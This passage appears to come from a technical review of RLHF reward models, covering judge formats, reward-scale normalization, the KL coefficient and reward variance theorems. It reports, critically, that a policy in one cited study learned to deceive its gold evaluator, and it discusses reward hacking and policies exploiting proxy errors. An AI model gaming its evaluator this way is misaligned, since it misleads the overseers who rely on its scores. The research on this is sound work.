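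The gold evaluator is a 32B Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counts as the winner. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues froze it, had it label about 21,800 more pairs, and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on those labels. At each size, they used supervised fine-tuning to train Answer-Only judges, which state their choice immediately, and GRPO with a reward for correct choices to train Thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first.

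Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. At 4B, GRPO raised the Thinking judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, trained with online DPO at β = 0.02. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The researchers saved a sample of stories every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, for the gold evaluator to compare. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

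The experiment paired the 4B policy with judges of all five sizes, and the 4B judges with policies of all four sizes. This gives eight settings, each run once with an Answer-Only judge and once with a Thinking judge. The table shows the gold Elo of the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge minus that of the policy trained with the Thinking judge, with 95% intervals.

| Policy | Judge | Gap at the peak | Gap in the average of the best five snapshots |
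|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

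The less accurate Answer-Only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. In the exception, the smallest policy peaked at 1,048 with the Thinking judge and 1,013 with the Answer-Only one. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but they come from resampling the recorded comparisons and leave out the variation between training runs. Four of the settings also use the same 4B judges. With the 4B policy, the Answer-Only judge is ahead in all five pairs of judges that the study compares.

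Judges larger than the policy still helped. The 4B policy's best five snapshots averaged 1,467 with the 4B Answer-Only judge, 1,513 with the 8B and 1,630 with the 14B. The results with Thinking judges were less regular, at 1,488 with the 8B judge and 1,437 with the 14B.

A difference in size can easily hide the effect of a judge's format. A researcher who compared the 8B Thinking judge (1,488) with the 4B Answer-Only judge (1,467) would conclude that thinking helps slightly. But the Answer-Only judge is ahead of the Thinking judge by 25 points when both are 8B and by 141 when both are 4B.

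Raychev and colleagues also fitted a regression to the 16 runs. For Answer-Only judges, doubling the judge's size is associated with 136 more Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with 176 more. For Thinking judges, the corresponding figures are 116 and 119. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 data points. They present it as a description of their runs, not a prediction.

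A further test varied accuracy without varying size, by training policies with versions of the 4B Thinking judge saved at several points in its own training. The version after 250 steps was a better reward model than the one after 300 steps, despite its lower accuracy (79.2% against 82.3%). The two judges had the same size and data, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that size matters only through static error.

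### Peak and final scores

The ranking can also depend on when the researcher stops training. In a separate set of runs with its own Elo ratings, Raychev and colleagues compared the trained 4B judges with the original Qwen3 models, again using a 4B policy. The trained Thinking judge's policy peaked at 803 at step 320, while the untrained Thinking judge's policy never rose above 542. By step 460 the order had reversed, with 542 for the untrained judge's policy and 501 for the trained judge's. Over the same 140 steps, the trained judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, even as the gold evaluator's rating fell. The trained Answer-Only judge's policy stayed ahead of the untrained version's throughout and peaked at 961, against 476.

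Little evidence supports the crossover. At step 450 the trained Thinking judge was still ahead by 577 to 414, so the gap changed by more than 200 points in ten steps. Swings of this size also make a single peak an unreliable measure. Averaging the scores of the best five snapshots reduces this problem, but those five were still chosen using the same gold evaluator that scored them.

Policy size affects when scores peak. With the 4B Thinking judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. A comparison at step 460 would measure the two smallest policies near their peaks and the 8B policy long after its peak. Across the eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between peak and end with Thinking judges and 60 with Answer-Only judges, so reporting final scores instead of peaks would widen the average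 gap between the formats.

All eight settings used the same β, which had a large effect of its own. In a sweep with an Answer-Only judge, the peak gold Elo rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the lowest value tested, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. This 765-point gap corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons and is far larger than any gap between judge formats in the table. There was no such sweep for the Thinking judges, so the format ranking might change if each judge had its best β. The existing data also can't show what would happen at matched KL divergence, because the KL values in the sweep's records had been smoothed and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

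### Dependence on the gold evaluator

Raychev and colleagues caution that the reversal does not establish whether reasoning itself does harm. The two kinds of judge differ in their training objective as well as their format, so the study compares two complete training pipelines. The gold evaluator is also a learned Answer-Only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so other Answer-Only judges may agree with it on unusual stories for reasons unrelated to quality. Stories with high gold ratings could also be monotonous. With the 4B policy and the 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating opened with the same line.

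As a check, they asked a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235B parameters, to compare the peak outputs on 40 prompts in each of two settings. Answer-Only won 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges. Its overall win rate was 52.5% (42 of 80), with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, which they call inconclusive. However, the gold Elo gaps in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80. If Answer-Only has an advantage under the second evaluator, it is probably much smaller than under the first.

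Liu and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. A Llama 3.1 8B policy scored highly under this evaluator when trained with a 4B reasoning judge, but not when trained with a 14B non-reasoning judge. The 14B judge nevertheless agreed slightly more with the evaluator on the static test (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the high-scoring policy had learned to produce responses that deceived the evaluator instead of answering the request, so its gold score isn't evidence of quality.

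In both studies, judges that matched the gold evaluator's format, either reasoning first or answering directly, led to higher gold scores. The results may instead depend on whether the reasoning judges were trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges on the evaluator's written reasoning. When they skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, the policies' gold scores collapsed as they had with non-reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues trained their Thinking judges without any reasoning from the gold evaluator, which produced none. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could rate both sets of policies with a gold evaluator that reasons and one that answers directly, and preferably with people as well.

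### Controls for size

Holding size fixed controls for it without extra training runs, but the result then applies only to that size. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared ways of combining reward models at 70 million and 160 million parameters and found that ensembles gained the most from the increase, so a study at only the smaller size would have underestimated how well they work at the larger one.

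Researchers also have to decide how to measure size. An ensemble of three reward models has three times the parameters of one, so its advantage could come from capacity alone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested this possibility with a single 1.3B model that has three output layers, each producing its own score. This model reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate 1.3B models, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from combining several scores. For judges that reason, matching the number of parameters does not match the amount of compute. The 8B judges of Liu and colleagues wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning per response, depending on how they were trained, and more reasoning generally led to higher gold scores.

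A second control is to repeat the comparison at several sizes and report each result separately. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) did this and found that ensembles still helped when the reward model had 1.3B parameters, about as many as the policy. Repeating the comparison multiplies the number of runs by the number of sizes, and training for the same number of steps at every size may not be fair. That study trained longer in its runs with the 1.3B reward model (6,000 PPO steps) because policies improved more slowly with large reward models.

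The most informative control is to train every policy with every reward model. Raychev and colleagues' design covers only one row and one column of this grid, so it cannot show whether a 14B judge helps an 8B policy as much as a 4B one. The full grid of five judge sizes, four policy sizes and two formats would take 40 runs, or 120 with three seeds. At 7,700 GPU-hours per run, the 120 runs would take more than 900,000 GPU-hours. A team that only wants to know whether a method's advantage holds when the reward model's size changes can test two methods at two reward-model sizes with one policy and three seeds, which takes 12 runs.

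## Reward scale and how to normalize it

Most reward models return a number in arbitrary units, unlike the judges in Raychev and colleagues' study, which only choose between two stories. Multiplying every score by four leaves a reward model's rankings and benchmark accuracy unchanged, but PPO with the same β produces a different policy. A comparison of reward models therefore needs either a common scale or a training method that scale does not affect.

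### Scale and the KL coefficient

The optimal policy depends on the scores only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying all of them by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the optimal policy.

If a prompt again has two equally likely responses whose scores differ by 1, and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better-scoring response with probability 0.88, at a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. If the developer multiplies the scores by 4, the probability rises to 0.9997 and the KL divergence to 0.69 nats, almost the maximum possible with two equally likely responses. Raising β to 2 then returns them to 0.88 and 0.33 nats.

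Suppose this reward model picks the truly better response on 80% of such prompts. The policy then gives the truly better response 73% of the time with the original scores and 80% with the multiplied scores. Both versions would have an accuracy of 80% on a static benchmark. But a larger scale isn't always better, because it can take the policy past the peak in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found.

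The same equivalence makes values of β hard to compare between papers. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found a KL penalty critical for stable PPO training and showed results with a coefficient of 0.05. They noted that Anthropic had used 0.001 and found no significant effect. The coefficients differ by a factor of 50, but the two penalties would have been equally strong relative to the reward if Anthropic's scores had one-fiftieth the spread of Zheng and colleagues' scores.

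Some rewards have a fixed range. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with PPO to write less toxic text. The reward was a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, and β was 0.15. Two responses can differ in reward by at most 1, which changes their relative odds under the optimal policy by a factor of about 790. If a learned reward model scored two responses 5 points apart, the same β would change their odds by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁴.

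### Why reward models arrive on different scales

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. If annotators agree on the better response 75% of the time, the gap that fits their labels is log 3 ≈ 1.1. If they agree 95% of the time, it is about 2.9. Two reward models can therefore learn the same ranking on different scales if one was trained on noisier labels. Labels from a single automatic judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair have no such noise, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow.

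The reward model's own mistakes also limit the gaps. As a simplification, suppose a reward model separates every training pair by the same gap m and ranks a share q of the pairs correctly. Its average loss is

−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m),

which is lowest at m = log[q / (1 − q)]. The best gap is 0.85 at 70% training accuracy, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

Training for more epochs usually raises accuracy on the training pairs more than on new ones. A reward model trained for three epochs may therefore have a much larger scale than one trained for one, without ranking new responses any better. A high learning rate can have a similar effect.

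Changes to the loss also affect reward scale. Some developers require the winner to lead by a margin, using −log σ(r_w − r_l − margin), which widens the gap between the two scores. A penalty on the square of each score narrows the gap. A penalty on (r_w + r_l)² pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero but doesn't limit the gap. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models with a small centering penalty and still normalized the scores before using them.

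These causes make scale a confounder, not just a source of noise. Reward models that fit their data better tend to be more accurate and also to have larger scales. If a study used the same β for every reward model, the more accurate ones would train their policies under a weaker effective penalty, and this difference would produce some of the correlation between accuracy and outcome. Overfitted reward models would add an error in the other direction, because their scales are large relative to their accuracy.

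### Fixed constants

The simplest normalization uses two numbers per reward model. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 responses from the initial policy to each of 500 training prompts, scored all 5,000 with each reward model, and computed the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Throughout policy training and evaluation they then used

r′(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ₀) / σ₀.

After normalization, every reward model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the initial policy's responses. Normalizing preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and discards only the original units. The normalization constants stay fixed during training, so a rise in the normalized reward still reflects a rise in the raw score.

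Dividing by the pooled standard deviation σ₀ can create a difference in effective β between reward models. The pooled variance σ₀² is the average variance among responses to the same prompt plus the variance of the prompts' average scores. Only the first part affects the optimal policy, because a constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels out. Suppose reward models A and B both have a variance of 1 within each prompt, but the variance of the prompts' average scores is 0 for A and 3 for B. Then σ₀ is 1 for A and 2 for B, so after normalization B's score gaps between responses to the same prompt are half the size of A's.

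Dividing by the square root of the average within-prompt variance avoids this:

σ_w = √( average over prompts of Var[r(x, y)] ).

This version equalizes the average reward variance on the initial policy, so it also removes a property that a study may want to keep.

Outliers distort both versions. Suppose 99% of the sampled responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% are broken outputs that score −30. The pooled standard deviation is then about 3.1, so normalization shrinks the gaps among ordinary responses by that factor, which is equivalent to tripling β for this reward model. Another reward model that scores the same broken outputs at −3 would be almost unaffected. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is much less sensitive to outliers.

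The constants also describe only the initial policy, so two reward models with equal spread at the start may have unequal spread on the responses the policy produces later.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues note that many PPO implementations initialize the critic with the reward model's weights. If the developer normalizes only the reward scores, the critic starts out predicting rewards on the old scale, and its estimates are wrong until it learns the new one. Rescaling the critic's output with the same two constants prevents this. They also point out that people who later use a trained PPO model may not know the normalization constants. If a study reports β without μ₀ and σ₀, readers can't work out how strong its penalty was.

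A researcher can instead compute the constants on reference responses, a fixed set written by people or by other models. For a set with mean μ_ref and standard deviation σ_ref, the formula is

r′(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ_ref) / σ_ref.

The constants then stay the same when the initial policy changes, which is useful in an experiment with several policies. Another version subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so a response that scores zero is rated as good as the reference. This subtraction doesn't change the optimum, and the researcher still has to divide by a measure of spread.

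The drawback of computing the standard deviation on a reference set is that the reward model may never score that kind of text during policy training. Reference sets often mix strong and weak answers from many models, while one policy's responses resemble each other. If reward models A and B both have a standard deviation of 2 on the reference set, both are divided by 2. But if their standard deviations on the policy's responses are 1 for A and 0.25 for B, the gaps between B's scores are still a quarter the size of A's after normalization.

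A reward model can behave differently on responses from a dataset than on responses from the policy. Razin and colleagues trained one of their reward models only on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked responses from various models. It ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs sampled from the initial policy.

### Constants recomputed during training

Batch whitening replaces the fixed constants with statistics of the current batch. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, describe it for a batch of B responses sampled from the current policy:

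r′ᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_B) / σ_B,

where μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of the B scores. Their reason for using it is that large or shifted scores make the gradient estimates noisy. A constant that cancels at the optimum can still disturb training from samples when the algorithm has no baseline to subtract.

Whitening equalizes the spread of scores at every step, which hides changes in the raw spread. As a policy settles on one kind of response, the raw standard deviation might fall from 2 to 0.5. Whitening then scales any remaining difference by a factor four times as large as at the start of training. If the KL penalty is outside the whitening, the effective β has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. Two reward models whose raw spreads shrink at different rates will therefore end training with different effective penalties, even though their whitened scores had a standard deviation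 of 1 in every batch. The whitened mean is always zero, so the researcher also has to record raw scores to see any progress.

Small batches add random error. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from 64 responses is typically off by about 9%, and one from 8 responses by about 27%. Running statistics, which average over many past batches, reduce this error but lag when the policy changes quickly.

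Zheng and colleagues tested several normalization methods while training 7B policies. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum had little effect on the course of training. Standardizing the rewards and clipping them made PPO more stable. Both tests concerned PPO's stability, so they don't show whether normalization changes which reward model produces the best policy.

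GRPO standardizes within each prompt. For a group of G responses to the same prompt, the advantage of response i, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Subtracting the mean score of each prompt's responses and dividing by their standard deviation removes any added constant and any positive multiplier, even when these differ from prompt to prompt. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03.

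GRPO's normalization removes information about how much the choice of response matters on each prompt. If a reward model gives four responses almost equal scores, the small differences may be noise, but GRPO gives them as much weight as large differences on other prompts. With only two responses per prompt, the advantages are always 1 and −1, whatever the gap, unless the scores tie. When all scores in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no signal. An outlier affects only its own group, but the effect can be severe. If one of eight responses scores far below the rest, its advantage is about −2.6 and the other seven get almost the same small positive value.

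Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a reward model that writes critiques. Omitting the division is reasonable there because the rewards follow a fixed scheme with meaningful units: −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and at least 1 for a right one. With the scores of a learned reward model, omitting it brings the scale problem back.

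### Ranks, clipping and sigmoid transforms

Ranks remove more than the units. A researcher can sample M responses to each prompt from the initial policy, score them once, and replace each training score with a win rate:

w(x, y) = share of the M responses that score lower than y, counting ties as half.

Any two reward models that rank the responses the same way now give identical rewards, even if their raw scores are not linearly related. If ties are rare and M is large, every reward model's win rates on the initial policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

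When the reward is a response's win rate u, the optimal policy reweights a uniform distribution of u by exp(u/β). Its KL divergence from the initial policy therefore depends only on β, so it is the same for every reward model. At β = 0.05 it is about 2.0 nats. Real training runs stop before the optimum, so their KL divergences can still differ.

Ranks discard the sizes of all gaps between scores, including any that reflect real differences in quality. They also saturate, because once a policy beats all M sampled responses, everything it writes gets a reward of 1 and it has no reward differences left to learn from. Ranking the responses within each training batch avoids this ceiling, but a response's reward then depends on which others are in its batch.

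Clipping limits extreme scores instead. Zheng and colleagues standardize the reward and then cut it off at ±δ:

r′ = clip((r − mean) / std, −δ, δ).

Zheng and colleagues clipped standardized scores to between −δ and δ, and one of their settings was δ = 0.3. If the standardized scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of them lie outside that range, so most responses receive exactly 0.3 or −0.3, which is close to a yes-or-no reward. Higher thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but they caution that those rewards didn't imply better results in human evaluation. They recommend a loose threshold combined with other constraints on the policy.

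A sigmoid limits the scores more gradually. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, mention two methods, PAR and LSC, that apply a sigmoid or its logarithm after centering the scores on the reference model's outputs or on a percentile. Developers use such transforms mainly to limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without becoming better. With a sigmoid, the reward is

r′(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

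where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer y to the reference.

The formula keeps rewards between 0 and 1 but does not remove differences in scale. Suppose two responses score 1 and 2 points above the reference. Their transformed rewards are 0.73 and 0.88, a gap of 0.15. If the developer first multiplies all scores by 4, the rewards become 0.982 and 0.9997, a gap of 0.018. The larger scale weakens the signal among good responses, whereas it would strengthen it without the sigmoid. A comparison that uses a sigmoid should therefore normalize the scores before applying it. The logarithm of the sigmoid also flattens out for good responses but falls almost linearly for bad ones, so very low scores can still produce outliers.

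### Which algorithms depend on scale

PPO uses the raw size of the scores. In Liu, Cohen and colleagues' formulation, each token has a reward of −β · log[π(token) / π_ref(token)], and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. In RLOO with two responses per prompt, the number Razin and colleagues used, each advantage is the difference between the two rewards. Multiplying the scores by four therefore makes the reward model's part of the advantage four times as large and leaves the KL part unchanged.

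Normalizing removes this dependence only if it happens before the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. In the whitening that Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe, the per-token rewards already include the penalty. If K is the penalized log-ratio and s the standard deviation, whitening turns r − βK into r/s − (β/s)K, which divides the score and the coefficient by the same number and leaves r/β unchanged. Standardizing advantages in PPO has the same effect, since they also include the penalty. These steps control the size of the updates, but two reward models with different scales still have different optimal policies. Reporting that rewards were whitened is therefore not enough to rule out scale as a confounder.

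GRPO has the same weakness. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the advantages contain only the reward model's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. Wang and Xiong instead include the KL penalty in the total reward they use for GRPO. Dividing that total by its standard deviation doesn't change the balance between score and penalty.

| Training method | Effect of multiplying all scores by a |
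|---|---|
| PPO or RLOO, raw scores | Same optimum as dividing β by a |
| PPO, whitening after the KL penalty is added | Same optimum as dividing β by a |
| PPO or RLOO, scores standardized before the penalty is added | None |
| GRPO, KL penalty as a separate loss term | None |
| GRPO, KL penalty inside the reward | Changes the balance between score and penalty |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Changes the balance between score and penalty |
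| Reward-weighted regression | Same as dividing β by a |
| DPO on labelled pairs, online DPO, best-of-N | None |

Reward-weighted regression is a simpler method that Tajwar and colleagues include in their comparison. It samples responses, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the policy to imitate them in proportion to their weights. The reward scale therefore directly affects how much each response counts in training. At β = 0.5, a response that scores one point more than another gets 7.4 times its weight. If all rewards are multiplied by four, it gets 2,981 times the weight, and the policy imitates almost nothing but the top response.

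The last row covers methods that use only the order of the scores. Tajwar and colleagues write out the DPO gradient, which contains the policy's and the initial policy's probabilities for the two responses but no reward-model score. If a reward model labelled the pairs, it affects training only through which response it picked as the winner, so the β in DPO is unrelated to the reward model's units. GRPO depends on somewhat more than order, because a transformation that stretches some gaps between scores more than others changes its advantages even if it preserves their order.

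Without a KL penalty, scale matters less in PPO and RLOO too. Multiplying the scores by a constant then multiplies the whole gradient by the same constant. The Adam optimizer, which most of these studies use, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the constant nearly cancels, although clipping the gradient norm can restore some of its effect. PPO's critic also has to learn to predict larger values when the scores are scaled up.

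Scale matters when several rewards are added together, even if the algorithm would remove the scale of a single reward. Wang and Xiong add a learned reward model's score to the share of written rules that a response satisfies. They multiply that share by 10 and subtract 7.5 so that it has about the same magnitude as the learned score. The 7.5 is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, but the factor of 10 determines how much the rules count relative to the learned score.

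Suppose the total reward is the sum of a rule-based score and a learned reward model's score. One response satisfies 90% of the rules and another 50%, a difference of 4 points after scaling. If the reward model scores the second response 1 point higher, the first still gets the higher total. With another reward model that ranks the responses the same way but scores the second 5 points higher, the second gets the higher total. GRPO standardizes only the total, so it cannot undo this effect of scale. Researchers who want to compare reward models in such a mixture have to normalize each component before adding them.

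### A comparison of two normalizations

Razin and colleagues measured how normalization affects a validation study, which is rarely done. They trained policies from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, using RLOO with β = 0.05 and the open reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five of the proxy reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the initial policy. They built another proxy from the gold reward by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This proxy ranks every pair correctly but gives the responses to those prompts nearly equal scores.

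The experiment was run twice, once with each reward model's scores divided by the pooled σ₀ and once with them divided by the within-prompt σ_w. The table gives the correlations between properties of the reward models and the increase in gold reward after one epoch, with Pearson first and Spearman second.

| Property of the reward model | Divided by σ₀ | Divided by σ_w |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.42, 0.54 |
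| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.07, −0.54 | 0.03, −0.37 |
| Accuracy on both | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| Reward variance, measured after dividing by σ₀ | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.28, 0.31 |

Every correlation with accuracy rose under the second normalization, and the correlation with reward variance fell. A researcher who reported only the Spearman correlation for accuracy on both kinds of response would find almost no relationship under the first normalization and a fairly strong one under the second, even though the reward models' rankings and the nominal β were the same in both.

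The second normalization changed the effective β by different amounts for different reward models. Calculating from the variances that Razin and colleagues report, it increased the scale of the scores by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.3 for four of the five trained reward models, 1.6 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback responses, and 2.8 for the perfectly accurate one. In the units of the first normalization, the perfectly accurate reward model trained its policy at a β of about 0.018 instead of 0.05, while most of the others were at about 0.04. Giving the most accurate reward model the largest increase in scale would be expected to raise the correlation between accuracy and outcome.

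Noise could also explain the change. The Spearman values are consistent with a set of six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.94. A few reward models swapping ranks is enough to produce the shifts in the table. Razin and colleagues ran the second version for a different purpose, to check whether reward variance still predicted how fast the proxy reward rose. It did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94 under both normalizations.

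They also report that varying β had no noticeable effect on their trends. This supports the choice of 0.05 but doesn't test the effect of normalization, because changing β rescales all the reward models by the same factor, whereas normalization affects each one differently. A direct test would train policies with each reward model under four conditions (raw scores, both fixed normalizations and win rates) and compare the resulting rankings. With six reward models and three seeds, that would take 72 runs.

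## Reward variance after the scales are matched

Two reward models with the same overall scale can still differ in how clearly they separate the responses of a particular policy. Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model needs enough separation, as well as accuracy, to train a policy efficiently. They measure separation by the reward variance, which for a prompt x and a policy π equals

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

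where y and y′ are two independent responses from π. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap between scores, and variance only on its size, so a reward model can be high on one and low on the other.

### Why low variance slows training

Suppose a policy gives response 1 with probability p and response 2 with probability 1 − p, and training adjusts only the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. The average reward then changes with the log-odds at the rate p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), and the reward variance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)².

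With p = 0.5 and a gap of 1 between the scores, the slope is 0.25. With a gap of 0.1 it is 0.025, although the ranking is the same. The slope also drops to about 0.01 if the gap stays at 1 but the policy gives one response 99% of the time. Both changes lower the variance and make the objective nearly flat, so each training step changes the policy very little and can't raise the gold reward much.

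### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues prove three results about gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The results assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Theorem 1 applies to any language model that generates tokens through a softmax. Let t be the time until the average of some reward, which can be the gold reward, has risen by γ on a given prompt. Then

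t ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

where V is the proxy's reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For small β, C = [1 − e^(−γ/9)] / (8L²J²), where L is the maximum response length in tokens and J is the greatest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters up to time t. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small along with the gradient, so training can't quickly leave the flat region. The bound works in one direction only. Low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance does not guarantee fast training.

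Theorem 2 assumes a tabular policy, in which every response has its own adjustable parameter. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by γ. It puts all responses in the right order but squeezes their scores into a tiny interval. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model with which, if β is small, the same increase takes a time at most proportional to 1/π₀(y*), where π₀(y*) is the initial probability of some sufficiently good response y*. This model gives y* a score of 1 and the other responses low scores, mostly in the wrong order. With n possible responses, it ranks at most a fraction 2/n of pairs correctly.

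A more general version of the theorem holds for almost any pair of accuracies. At nearly every accuracy level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The result is specific to policy gradient methods, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Theorem 3 also assumes a tabular policy and a small β for its fast cases. It uses two reward models that each score a different good response 1 and every other response −1. Some initial policies often produce the first good response and almost never the second, and others do the reverse. With each reward model, one kind of policy trains quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, even if all the policies start with the same gold reward. This is one possible mechanism for the lineage gap in RewardBench 2.

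Multiplying the squeezed scores in Theorem 2 by a large enough constant removes the low variance, so that construction depends partly on the reward's units. In Theorem 3, rescaling would help if gradients were exact, but not in practice, where they are estimated from samples. If the rewarded response appears once in a million samples, nearly all the sampled scores are −1, and multiplying them by a constant leaves them equal.

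### How much the bound implies

In the main experiment, the normalized reward variances of the proxies ranged from 0.111 to 0.630, a ratio of 5.7. The lower bound on training time in Theorem 1 scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is only about 1.8 times as long for the lowest variance as for the highest. The proofs for tabular policies use a sharper bound with an exponent of −1/2, which gives a factor of 2.4.

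These ratios assume that C is the same for both reward models, which may not be true because J depends on the path that training takes. With the 512-token limit used in the experiments, 8L² is already about 2.1 million, so the bound is probably far too low to predict real training times. The theorem explains why training stalls as variance approaches zero, but experiments are needed to determine whether a sixfold difference in variance matters.

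### Six reward models and one policy

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to make the initial policy and again used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For a share of the prompts, which ranged from 0% to 100% across the proxies, they replaced the dataset's response pairs with pairs sampled from the initial policy. They labelled all the pairs with the gold reward. The sixth proxy was the artificial one from the section on reward scale, which ranks every pair correctly but has low variance.

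They trained a policy with each proxy three times using RLOO, and normalized the scores by the pooled standard deviation. Training lasted six epochs, which is three full passes over the 8,284 training prompts because two epochs make one pass in the library they used.

| Proxy's training pairs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
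| 100% from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| None (perfectly accurate, low variance) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

On-policy accuracy here is measured on pairs sampled from the initial policy, and off-policy accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The ranks in the last column follow from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report, because only one ordering without ties fits those correlations.

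Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, compared with −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. With six reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial proxy, which has by far the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five trained proxies, variance and on-policy accuracy have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, and both have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the gold gain. The trained proxies therefore provide no evidence that variance matters more than on-policy accuracy. Only the artificial proxy separates the two properties. The policy trained with it improved slowly despite the proxy's perfect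 rankings, as the theory predicts, but it still beat the policy trained with the 0% proxy, which had nearly three times the variance and an on-policy accuracy of only 58.7%.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, policies trained on proxies plateaued sooner, and their gold reward could fall as they exploited errors in the proxy. A study that stops after one epoch therefore gives more weight to variance than one that trains until the gold reward levels off.

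### What the normalized variance measures

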